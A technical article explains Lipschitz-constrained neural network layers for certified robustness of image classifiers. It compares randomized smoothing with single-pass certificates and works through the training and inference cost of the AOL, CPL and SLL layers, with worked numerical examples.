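# The Computational Cost of Lipschitz-Constrained Layers for Certified Robustness

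## Certificates, layers and how cost is counted

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network has a known limit on how much its output can change for a given change in its input. Researchers build such networks mainly to classify images with certified robustness, which means that each prediction comes with a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can alter the prediction. After training, computing this distance takes almost no extra work. The extra computation comes mainly during training, because each update to the weights can break the limit, so the training procedure has to enforce it again in every layer at every step. The many ways of enforcing it differ a lot in the arithmetic, memory and time they need.

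An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, computed to make a network give a wrong answer. Most defences resist only the attacks their designers tried. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade in which better attacks kept weakening such defences, which is why researchers want a guarantee instead.

### From a score gap to a guaranteed radius

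A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write $F(x)$ for the vector of scores that the network gives to an input $x$. The Lipschitz constant of $F$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, i.e. the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair $x, x'$. Distances here are Euclidean ($\ell_2$): the square root of the summed squared differences, over all pixel values on the input side and over all class scores on the output side. A function is 1-Lipschitz if $L$ is at most 1, so that it never increases a distance.

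Now take a 1-Lipschitz $F$ that predicts class $y$ at $x$, and let an attacker add a perturbation $\delta$. The score vector can move by at most $\|\delta\|_2$. To change the prediction, the attacker has to close the gap between $F_y$ and some other score $F_j$. Spending the whole movement on lowering $F_y$ closes the gap by $\|\delta\|_2$. Splitting it works better: lower $F_y$ by $\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ and raise $F_j$ by the same amount. That is still a movement of length $\|\delta\|_2$, but the gap closes by $\sqrt{2}\,\|\delta\|_2$. No other split beats this (it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the difference of two coordinates), so

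$$F_y(x+\delta)-F_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; F_y(x)-F_j(x)-\sqrt{2}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The prediction holds for as long as the right-hand side stays positive for every $j$, and the runner-up is the first class to catch up. The guaranteed radius is therefore

$$R(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

If the Lipschitz constant is $L$ instead of 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this form of the result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and based a training method on it.

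Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a score of 2.1 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and less for everything else. The gap is 0.5, so the certified radius is $0.5/1.414 = 0.354$. A perturbation of length 0.3 can at worst lower "cat" to 1.888 and raise "dog" to 1.812, so "cat" still wins. At length 0.354 the two could tie at 1.85. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.354 can shift a single colour value by 90 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by about 1.6 steps each. Many papers report results at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. This image is certified at that radius because its gap exceeds $\sqrt{2}\times 0.141 = 0.2$.

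A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. The usual measure of success is therefore certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size.

A large gap is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues plotted how the gap changes around one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary residual network had a gap of 10.2 at the picture, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

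### Randomized smoothing, the alternative that moves the cost to inference

The certificate above needs one forward pass, since the scores are already there and the rest is a subtraction and a division. The best-known competing method needs far more. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier and replaces its prediction by a vote: add Gaussian noise to the input many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner of the vote cannot change within the radius

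$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two classes under that noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound on it by sampling. Certifying a large radius requires a bound very close to 1. Even if all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the largest radius the method can certify with 99.9% confidence is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.001^{1/n})$, which is about $1.5\sigma$ for 100 samples, $2.5\sigma$ for 1,000 and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs. Predicting an ImageNet label without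 a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 samples.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, later made certification more than three times faster by choosing the number of samples separately for each input, which reduced the certified radius by at most 0.05. A threefold saving on 100,000 evaluations still leaves more than 30,000, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives 100,000 as standard practice and lists speed as the method's main weakness. The most direct comparison comes from image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, produced Lipschitz certificates around 600 times faster than smoothing did on the same type of GPU,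 with comparable guarantees.

Smoothing places no constraints on the underlying network, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence that had been made to work on full-resolution ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since extended single-pass Lipschitz certification to ImageNet with models of a billion parameters. Smoothing's guarantee holds with high probability, whereas the Lipschitz certificate is deterministic. The choice is therefore largely about when to do the extra computation, because smoothing requires it for every certified input for as long as the system runs, while a Lipschitz constraint requires it mostly during training.

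### Why every layer needs its own tight bound

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers easily gives an upper bound. If one layer stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two in sequence stretch them by at most $L_1L_2$. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of its weight matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions.

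The product bound is valid but often very loose. It is tight only when the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Consider a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a bound of $2^{20}$, about a million, while the true constant is still 1. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound, so it is about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

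Trained networks have a milder version of this problem. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their product bound with the steepest slope they could find by searching. The bound was 39.9 times larger than that slope in an ordinarily trained network, but only 1.42 times larger after training that penalised the bound. The median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Both ratios may slightly overstate how loose the bound is, because a search can miss the steepest point. But such a large drop is hard to explain by search error alone, and it suggests that training can make the product bound nearly tight.

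The common approach goes further and makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, so the product is 1 at any depth. The bound no longer explodes, but the network's response to useful differences between images can shrink with depth. Suppose each of 20 layers has a largest singular value of exactly 1, but shrinks the directions that matter for telling cats from dogs by a factor of 0.9. Then the scores change along those directions with a slope of $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12. An image at distance 1 from the decision boundary gets a certified radius of at most 0.12, which is correct but far smaller than the true distance.

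*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) described the same effect during training. The gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the weights, travels backwards through the layers. A 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or reduce the gradient's length but never increase it, so any reductions accumulate with depth.

An orthogonal layer avoids both problems. All its singular values equal 1, so it preserves distances in the forward pass and gradient lengths in the backward pass, and a stack of orthogonal layers is again orthogonal. If the input and output sizes differ, the best available option is a semi-orthogonal layer, whose singular values are still all 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that this constraint does not limit what a network can express in one important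 case. If a network with norm-bounded weights computes a function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Designers still rely on this reasoning. For example, the object detector *LipSSD* (2026) keeps all its singular values near 1.

The practical harm from attenuation is less clear. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) trained seven layer designs under equal conditions and saw no evidence of vanishing gradients in those that only bound the norm. Orthogonality is a good way to keep the bound tight, but the theory is not enough to predict which layer will certify the most images.

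### Why convolutions are harder than dense layers

In a dense layer the weight matrix is the linear map, so constraining the layer means constraining a matrix already stored in memory. A convolution stores only a small kernel and slides it over the image. The linear map it defines is a much larger matrix, in which the kernel weights repeat at shifted positions, and the certificate depends on the singular values of this larger matrix. For an image of 16 × 16 positions with 128 channels (the numbers stored at each position), the matrix has 32,768 rows and as many columns, or about 1.07 billion entries, while a 3 × 3 kernel for the same layer has 147,456 weights.

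A convolution can have a larger norm than its kernel flattened into a matrix with one row per output channel, because neighbouring applications of the kernel overlap and most pixels enter the output several times. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that the norm of the convolution lies between the norm of the flattened kernel and $\sqrt{n}$ times that norm, where $n$ is the largest number of kernel positions that share an input value. For a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, $n$ is 9, so constraining the flattened kernel to norm 1 can leave a layer with a norm as high as 3. Dividing every kernel by 3 guarantees a norm of at most 1, but over many layers it removes most of the signal.

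Making a convolution orthogonal is harder still, because making its flattened kernel orthogonal is not enough. Orthogonalising the big matrix directly takes far too much computation. Working in the frequency domain can take less, but it generally produces a kernel as large as the image. Designers want a 3 × 3 kernel whose big matrix is orthogonal, and a way to search among such kernels by gradient descent. Layer designs differ mostly in how they solve this problem.

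### MaxMin, an activation that loses nothing

The activation function, the nonlinear step between linear layers, must also respect the Lipschitz limit. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards the gradient wherever it outputs zero. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with norm-bounded weights and ReLU-like activations keeps a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so it cannot represent the absolute value function.

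The replacement, MaxMin, divides the values in a layer into pairs and outputs the larger of each pair followed by the smaller, so $(-1, 3, 0.5, 2)$ becomes $(3, -1, 2, 0.5)$. This only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the vector and of any gradient passing back through it. It is nonlinear because the order depends on the input. It uses one comparison per pair and no multiplications, so its arithmetic is negligible beside that of a convolution.

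MaxMin is the standard activation in 1-Lipschitz networks, but ReLU can work too in some cases. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) showed that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output.

### Power iteration and its warm start

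Many designs need the spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ at some point, and computing all the singular values to get the largest one would be wasteful. Power iteration estimates it by repeated multiplication. Start with a random vector $u$ and repeat

$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|_2},\qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|_2},$$

then take $u^\top W v$ as the estimate. Each round multiplies the part of $u$ along each singular direction by the square of that singular value, so the direction with the largest one soon dominates. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1 and a start halfway between the two directions, the estimates run 1.844, 1.988, 1.999. Convergence is slower when the top two singular values are close together. The estimate also approaches the true value from below, so an early stop makes a certificate slightly too generous.

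A convolution's full matrix doesn't need to be written out. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) alternated the convolution with its transpose, which is itself a convolution with a rearranged kernel. One round takes about as much computation as two convolutions on a single image.

During training, even a few rounds per layer per step would be more than necessary, because the weights change only slightly between steps and the previous step's vector $u$ is already close to the right direction. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) uses this vector as a warm start and runs one round per update, which keeps the estimate current as the weights change. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that their version adds about as much computation as one extra example per batch, or about 0.4%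 for a batch of 256.

Implementations also tend to skip the backward pass through the iteration and treat $u$ and $v$ as constants. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a shortcut of this kind did not hurt performance on a subset of Atari games. This is somewhat reassuring, although playing Atari games is a different task from certification.

### Two kinds of cost

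Prach and colleagues distinguish what a layer computes on its weights from what it computes on its inputs. This distinction explains most of the differences in training time between designs. It relies on a parameterisation, which is a differentiable map from free parameters, which the optimiser can change without restriction, to weights that satisfy the constraint. Each layer then carries out a training step as follows.

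1. The parameterisation turns the free parameters into constrained weights.
2. The layer applies those weights to every example in the batch.
3. The backward pass runs through step 2 and then through step 1, to find out how each free parameter affected the loss.
4. The optimiser changes the free parameters, so the constrained weights are out of date and the next training step has to compute them again.

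The weight-side cost comes from step 1, which runs once per training step regardless of batch size. The input-side cost comes from step 2 and grows with batch size. An ordinary convolution has only an input-side cost, but a constrained layer may add to either cost.

Step 3 is needed because the optimiser uses gradients with respect to the free parameters. If the parameterisation consists of 20 matrix products, the backward pass must go back through all 20. This takes the same order of computation as the forward pass, so it multiplies the total by a constant, and forward counts are enough for comparing designs.

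The backward pass also uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which must stay in memory until then. A layer that performs five successive convolutions stores about five sets of activations, where an ordinary layer stores one. An iterative weight parameterisation also stores the matrices from every iteration. This extra memory can determine whether a model fits on a GPU.

After training, steps 3 and 4 are no longer needed and the weights stop changing, so one can run the parameterisation a final time and store (cache) the result. Inference then skips the weight-side computation, and a layer whose parameterisation returns an ordinary kernel runs exactly as fast as an unconstrained convolution. Caching does not reduce extra work on the input side, so a layer that applies two convolutions to each image during training still applies two in deployment.

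Let the batch have $b$ examples, each an image of $s \times s$ positions with $c$ channels, and let the kernel cover $k \times k$ positions with $c$ input and $c$ output channels. We count computation in multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Three quantities serve as standards of comparison.

- $C = b s^2 c^2 k^2$ is the number of MACs in a standard convolution. The output has $b s^2 c$ values, and each one is a sum of $c k^2$ products.
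- $M = b s^2 c$ is the number of values in the layer's input, and so the memory for one set of activations.
- $P = c^2 k^2$ is the number of weights in the kernel, and so the memory for one kernel-sized intermediate result.

The batch size appears in $C$ and $M$ but not in $P$. If a parameterisation costs $W$ MACs per training step, then a layer with an otherwise standard convolution costs

$$\frac{C+W}{b} = s^2c^2k^2 + \frac{W}{b}$$

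The number of MACs per example has a fixed term and a weight-side term that falls as $1/b$, where $b$ is the batch size. Doubling the batch halves the weight-side term because twice as many examples share one run of the parameterisation. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) use this in *Orthogonium*, a software library of constrained layers, by building explicit kernels once per update. They report at most 1.13 times the running time of a plain convolution at batch size 256. Memory limits the batch size, since $M$ grows in proportion to it.

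MACs are an imperfect measure of running time. A GPU performs many operations in parallel, and small layers leave much of it idle. When Prach and colleagues doubled the width of a standard network, each convolution needed four times the MACs, but the time per epoch (one pass through the training data) at most roughly doubled. MAC counts also leave out the length of training, and certifiable objectives typically need longer schedules to converge, according to Boissin and colleagues. The counts do show well how a design's computation will grow with the number of channels, the image size and the batch size.

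### An early layer and a late layer

Convolutional networks usually shrink the image and add channels with depth. The medium-sized network in the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* is typical. It takes 32 × 32 images in batches of 256 and starts with 64 channels, then halves the image size and doubles the channels from one block to the next. Two of its 3 × 3 convolutions serve as worked examples. The early layer is from the second block, with $s = 16$ and $c = 128$, and the late layer is from the fourth, with $s = 4$ and $c = 512$.

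| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Image size $s \times s$ | 16 × 16 | 4 × 4 |
| Channels $c$ | 128 | 512 |
| $C$, MACs of a standard convolution | 9.66 billion | 9.66 billion |
| $M$, values in the input | 8.39 million | 2.10 million |
| $P$, weights in the kernel | 0.15 million | 2.36 million |
| $c^3$, MACs of one $c \times c$ matrix product | 2.10 million | 134 million |
| $c^3$ as a share of $C$ | 0.02% | 1.4% |

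As standard convolutions, the two layers require the same amount of computation, $C$, because the late layer has one-sixteenth as many positions as the early one and its $c^2$ is 16 times larger.

The computation on the weights does not balance out in this way. Orthogonalising or inverting a matrix reduces to products of $c \times c$ matrices, and each product takes $c^3$ MACs regardless of image size. That number is 64 times larger in the late layer. Suppose a parameterisation needs the equivalent of 100 such products per training step. In the early layer, this adds about 2% to the computation for the convolution. In the late layer, it adds 139%, which is more than the convolution itself requires. With a batch of 32 instead of 256, the two figures become 17% and about 1,100%.

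These figures follow from the ratio $c^3/C = c/(b s^2 k^2)$, which grows eightfold each time the network halves the image's height and width and doubles the channels. Of the total $c^3$ across this network's four blocks with 3 × 3 kernels, 88% is in the fourth. Power iteration on the full convolution is an exception, because one round takes $2s^2c^2k^2$ MACs, or $2C/b$, which is the same in both layers and under 1% of the convolution's MACs at this batch size.

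Memory use shifts in the same direction. In the early layer, one set of activations is 57 times the size of the kernel, so a few extra kernel-sized intermediates add little, while each extra copy of the activations takes about 34 megabytes at 32-bit precision. In the late layer, the kernel is slightly larger than the activations of the whole batch, so a design that stores many versions of its weights uses a lot of memory there.

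## Bounding the norm without orthogonality: AOL, CPL and SLL

The constrained layers that need the least computation are not required to be orthogonal. Their spectral norm is kept at or below 1, but their other singular values may be smaller. The obvious way to do this is to divide the weights by their spectral norm. The scaling has to be part of every training step, so that the optimiser can look for weights that still fit the data after it. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) points out that dividing only once, after training, works badly because each division narrows the range of the network's scores and the effect multiplies over the layers.

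AOL (Almost-Orthogonal Lipschitz layer) replaces the norm with a closed-form bound and scales each input channel separately. CPL (Convex Potential Layer) uses the norm itself, estimated by power iteration, but needs a second convolution on every input. SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz Layer) combines CPL's structure with AOL's bound.

### AOL: a scaling factor for every column

For a dense layer with parameter matrix $P$, AOL computes $PDx+b$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries

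$$D_{ii}=\Big(\sum_j \big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

A column of zeros gets the factor 0. Entry $(i,j)$ of $P^\top P$ is the inner product of columns $i$ and $j$, so the sum is the squared length of column $i$ plus its overlap with every other column. A column that overlaps a lot with the rest gets a smaller factor.

To see why $PD$ has a norm of at most 1, take any unit vector $v$ and write $w=Dv$ and $M=P^\top P$. Then

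$$\|PDv\|_2^2=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}w_iw_j\;\le\;\sum_{i,j}|M_{ij}|\,\frac{w_i^2+w_j^2}{2}\;=\;\sum_i\Big(\sum_j|M_{ij}|\Big)w_i^2\;\le\;\sum_i v_i^2=1 .$$

The first inequality follows from $2|w_iw_j|\le w_i^2+w_j^2$, and the equality after it holds because $M$ is symmetric. In the last step, the sum in brackets is $1/D_{ii}^2$, which cancels the $D_{ii}^2$ in $w_i^2$. Computing $D$ takes one matrix product and no iteration.

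Take a matrix with columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^\top P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row sums are 2 and 3, so AOL divides the first column by $\sqrt2$ and the second by $\sqrt3$:

$$PD=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&0.577\\0&0.577\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $P$ are 1.618 and 0.618, and those of $PD$ are 1 and 0.408. Dividing $P$ by its norm would give 1 and 0.382, so AOL's matrix is slightly closer to orthogonal in this example.

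After rescaling, the largest singular value of a two-column matrix is always exactly 1, but with three or more columns it can be smaller. Suppose three columns have length 1 and pairwise inner products of 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. The absolute values in each row of the Gram matrix sum to 1.5, but the squared norm of the original matrix is only 1.25, because no input can make all three inner products contribute positively. After rescaling, the norm is $\sqrt{1.25/1.5}=0.913$. Twenty layers with this norm would shrink every signal to at most 16% of its length.

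The bound is much looser for large random matrices. In a 512 × 512 matrix with independent Gaussian entries, each column has a small overlap with each of the 511 others, and these overlaps add up to about 18 times the column's squared length. The rescaled matrix has a norm of about 0.46 and shrinks a typical vector to 23% of its length. Prach and Lampert therefore start training at points where the bound is tight. They initialize layers that preserve the size of their input as the identity, and all others with random orthogonal columns.

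The bound is tight whenever the columns of $P$ are orthogonal, because $P^\top P$ is then diagonal and $D$ only sets the length of each column to 1. AOL can therefore express every orthogonal matrix, as well as many others. Prach and Lampert expected training to favour orthogonal matrices, since overlapping columns reduce the range of outputs and so increase the loss. They checked this by computing $J^\top J$ for a trained 3 × 3 convolution with full matrix $J$. The result would be the identity if the layer were orthogonal. Most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most others very close to 0, although in a second architecture a few off-diagonal entries were clearly not zero.

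*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial mathematical reason. For a given $P$, AOL's choice brings the scaled matrix closest to orthogonal among all diagonal scalings that a row-sum argument of this kind can justify. The theorem compares scalings of one fixed matrix and does not show where gradient descent will take $P$, so the evidence for the drift still comes mostly from measurement. Araujo and colleagues also note that the row-sum condition is stricter than it needs to be. Better scalings exist, but finding them means solving an optimisation problem over matrices, which is impractical for large layers.

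### From matrix to kernel, and what it costs

A convolution's full matrix has a billion entries in the early layer, so AOL cannot multiply it by its transpose directly. Instead, it convolves the kernel with itself, which gives the inner products of all pairs of columns. This works because each inner product depends only on the two channels involved and the offset between the two positions.

A one-dimensional convolution with a single channel and kernel $(1,2)$ shows how AOL works. Each input value enters two outputs, with weights 1 and 2, so its column of the convolution matrix has squared length 5. It shares one output with each neighbour, so its column has an inner product of 2 with each neighbouring column. These sum to $5+2+2=9$, and AOL divides the kernel by the square root, 3. The rescaled kernel maps a long row of ones to a row of ones, so its norm cannot be below 1.

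With many channels, the factor for input channel $i$ is

$$d_i=\Big(\sum_{p}\sum_{j}\Big|\sum_{o}\big(P^{(j,o)}*P^{(i,o)}\big)_p\Big|\Big)^{-1/2},$$

where $P^{(i,o)}$ is the $k\times k$ slice of the kernel from input channel $i$ to output channel $o$, and $p$ runs over the $(2k-1)^2$ possible offsets. The same factor applies at every position in the image. This is slightly too strict near the border, where some of the overlaps are missing, but the formula needs no knowledge of the image size. It also works for any padding that is itself 1-Lipschitz, and for dilated kernels, which are ordinary kernels with zeros in fixed places.

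For each choice of $i$, $j$ and $o$, the formula multiplies each of the $k^2$ weights in one slice by each of the $k^2$ weights in the other exactly once, at some offset. That makes $k^4$ products for each of $c^3$ combinations, or $c^3k^4$ MACs. The result has $c^2(2k-1)^2$ entries, which approaches $4P$ for large kernels, where $P$ is the number of kernel weights. The *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* puts the weight-side memory at about $5P$, including the parameters themselves.

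Relative to the convolution that the layer performs anyway, the rescaling costs

$$\frac{c^3k^4}{C}=\frac{c^3k^4}{b\,s^2c^2k^2}=\frac{c\,k^2}{b\,s^2}.$$

In the early layer this is $128\cdot 9/(256\cdot 256)$, or 1.8%. In the late layer it is $512\cdot 9/(256\cdot 16)$, or 112.5%, so computing 512 scaling factors takes more arithmetic than applying the layer to 256 images.

Dense layers are the extreme case, with $s=k=1$ and a ratio of $c/b$. The largest network that Prach and Lampert trained had twelve 3 × 3 convolutions with 192 channels on 8 × 8 images, followed by 14 dense layers of width 3,072, with batches of 250. The rescaling adds 11% to the computation of each convolution, but for each dense layer it takes 12 times as much computation as the layer itself. By this count, about 80% of the network's forward computation in training was spent computing scaling factors. AOL adds little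 computation to convolutions on reasonably large images, but it can add a lot elsewhere.

Caching the product $PD$ removes all of this overhead, because $PD$ is an ordinary kernel. Inference then takes $C$ MACs and $M+P$ values of memory, and Prach and colleagues measured no overhead relative to standard networks.

### CPL: a downhill step that cannot separate two points

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) starts from residual networks. Each residual layer moves its input by a small amount, so passing an input through a deep residual network resembles moving a point through space in many steps. If every step is short enough and goes downhill on a convex function (one shaped like a bowl, without separate valleys), two nearby points cannot move farther apart.

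The limit on the step size is easiest to see in one dimension. On the parabola $\tfrac12 Lx^2$ the slope at $x$ is $Lx$, so a step of size $h$ against the slope takes $x$ to $(1-hL)x$. Distances between points don't grow if $1-hL$ lies between −1 and 1, so the largest permitted step size is $h=2/L$. A step of this size moves $x$ past the minimum to $-x$, where the parabola has the same height.

CPL uses the convex function

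$$f(x)=\tfrac12\sum_i \mathrm{relu}(w_i^\top x+b_i)^2 ,$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of a weight matrix $W$. Its gradient is $W^\top\mathrm{relu}(Wx+b)$, and this gradient changes by at most $\|W\|_2^2$ per unit of distance. Taking the longest permitted step gives the layer

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\,\mathrm{relu}(Wx+b).$$

Away from the kinks of the ReLU, the layer's Jacobian is $I-2\,W^\top S\,W/\|W\|_2^2$, where $S$ is diagonal with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of $W^\top SW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its norm is at most 1. The layer is continuous, so the 1-Lipschitz bound also holds across the kinks.

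With a single input, $W=1$ and $b=0$, the layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)=-|x|$, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Adding the input back thus lets the layer represent a function that plain norm-bounded ReLU networks cannot. Meunier and colleagues left open which 1-Lipschitz functions a stack of CPL layers can approximate. Brau and colleagues connect the later single-output approximation theorem for residual ReLU networks to CPL and SLL, and regard it as evidence that the residual term helps expressiveness as well as optimisation.

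Adding the input back also requires the output to have the same size as the input. Meunier and colleagues change sizes outside the layer, appending channels of zeros to widen the network and pooling or dropping channels to narrow it. All of these operations are 1-Lipschitz and need almost no computation.

A CPL layer applies $W$ and then its transpose, so the convolutional version performs two convolutions with the same kernel weights. This takes $2C$ MACs and no extra parameters. Training memory is about $3M$ on the input side, because the backward pass uses the input and the values before and after the ReLU. In the early layer, the two extra sets of activations take 67 megabytes.

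In contrast, the weight-side computation is small. One warm-started round of power iteration per training step adds only 0.8% of $C$, and training takes about $2.01C$ in both the early and the late layer. Before certifying, Meunier and colleagues run 100 rounds once per layer so that the estimate converges. This takes 200 convolutions on one image, fewer than an ordinary convolutional layer performs on one training batch.

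Some closed-form bounds on the norm take less computation, but Meunier and colleagues avoided them because a loose bound makes the layer contract too much. If the bound on $\|W\|_2^2$ is twice the true value, the step is half as long as it could be. With all units active, the input's component along the strongest direction is then multiplied by $1-1=0$ instead of $-1$, so the layer erases that component rather than reflecting it.

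Caching removes the power iteration but not the second convolution, so CPL needs twice as many MACs as AOL at inference. Prach and colleagues found CPL only slightly slower to train than a standard convolution despite its higher MAC count, and attributed this to GPU parallelism and shared overheads. They measured a clear loss of throughput at inference.

### SLL: the residual form with AOL's bound

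Araujo and colleagues noticed that AOL and CPL rest on the same condition. Write $P$ for $W^\top$, and let $T$ be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that $T-P^\top P$ has no negative eigenvalues. Then both of these layers are 1-Lipschitz:

$$x\mapsto PT^{-1/2}x+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad x\mapsto x-2\,P\,T^{-1}\,\mathrm{relu}(P^\top x+b).$$

The condition is equivalent to $PT^{-1/2}$ having a norm of at most 1, so the linear layer is 1-Lipschitz. The argument for CPL, with $PT^{-1/2}$ in place of $W^\top/\|W\|_2$, shows that the residual layer is too. Combining the two choices of $T$ with the two kinds of layer gives four designs.

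| Choice of $T$ | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| $\|P\|_2^2$ in every diagonal entry | Division by the spectral norm | CPL |
| Row sums of $\lvert P^\top P\rvert$ | AOL | SLL |

Conditions of this form are typical of semidefinite programming (SDP), which optimises over matrices under eigenvalue constraints. SLL is named after SDP, although the layer uses a known solution and never runs a solver.

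SLL generalises the row sums a little further by learning a positive number $q_i$ for each column:

$$T_{ii}=\sum_j\big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

The proof for AOL still works if $2|w_iw_j|\le w_i^2+w_j^2$ is replaced by the weighted inequality $2|w_iw_j|\le \frac{q_j}{q_i}w_i^2+\frac{q_i}{q_j}w_j^2$. Training can then adjust the weights $q_i$ to control how much each column shrinks. In the 2 × 2 example, equal $q$'s give $T$ the entries 2 and 3. Halving $q_2$ changes them to 1.5 and 4, so the first column shrinks less and the second shrinks more.

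The ratios have to be exact reciprocals of each other, but the first implementation used $q_j/(q_i+10^{-6})$ to avoid dividing by zero. This makes almost no difference while the $q$'s are near 1, but if training reduces them to $10^{-6}$, every ratio becomes 1/2 and $T$ is half as large as it should be. Where the original bound was tight, the largest eigenvalue of $PT^{-1}P^\top$ is then 2 instead of 1, and the layer can have the factor $1-4=-3$ in that direction. The layer can then triple a distance, but the certificate is valid only if the layer never increases one.

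Kai Hu, later a co-author of *LipNeXt*, reported the problem, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results in which exponentials of free parameters replace the $q$'s. For their largest network on CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy fell from 27.3% to 20.6% at radius 1, but only from 65.8% to 64.8% at 36/255. A tiny constant in a denominator had invalidated the guarantee without visibly disrupting training, so checking the norm separately after training seems well worth the small amount of extra work.

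SLL performs CPL's two convolutions on the inputs and AOL's self-convolution on the weights, for a total of $2C+c^3k^4$ MACs. The learned $q$'s add only $c$ parameters. The table gives the counts for the forward pass of one training step, with memory in millions of stored values.

| | Standard | AOL | CPL | SLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACs, early layer | $C$ | $1.02C$ | $2.01C$ | $2.02C$ |
| MACs, late layer | $C$ | $2.13C$ | $2.01C$ | $3.13C$ |
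| Memory, formula | $M+P$ | $M+5P$ | $3M+P$ | $3M+5P$ |
| Memory, early layer | 8.5 | 9.1 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, late layer | 4.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 18.1 |
| MACs at inference, cached | $C$ | $C$ | $2C$ | $2C$ |

AOL takes less computation than CPL early in the network, and CPL takes slightly less at the end. On average, AOL takes $1.32C$, CPL $2.01C$ and SLL $2.32C$ over the four blocks of 3 × 3 convolutions in the network that contains the two worked layers. A network could also use AOL in the early blocks and CPL in the last.

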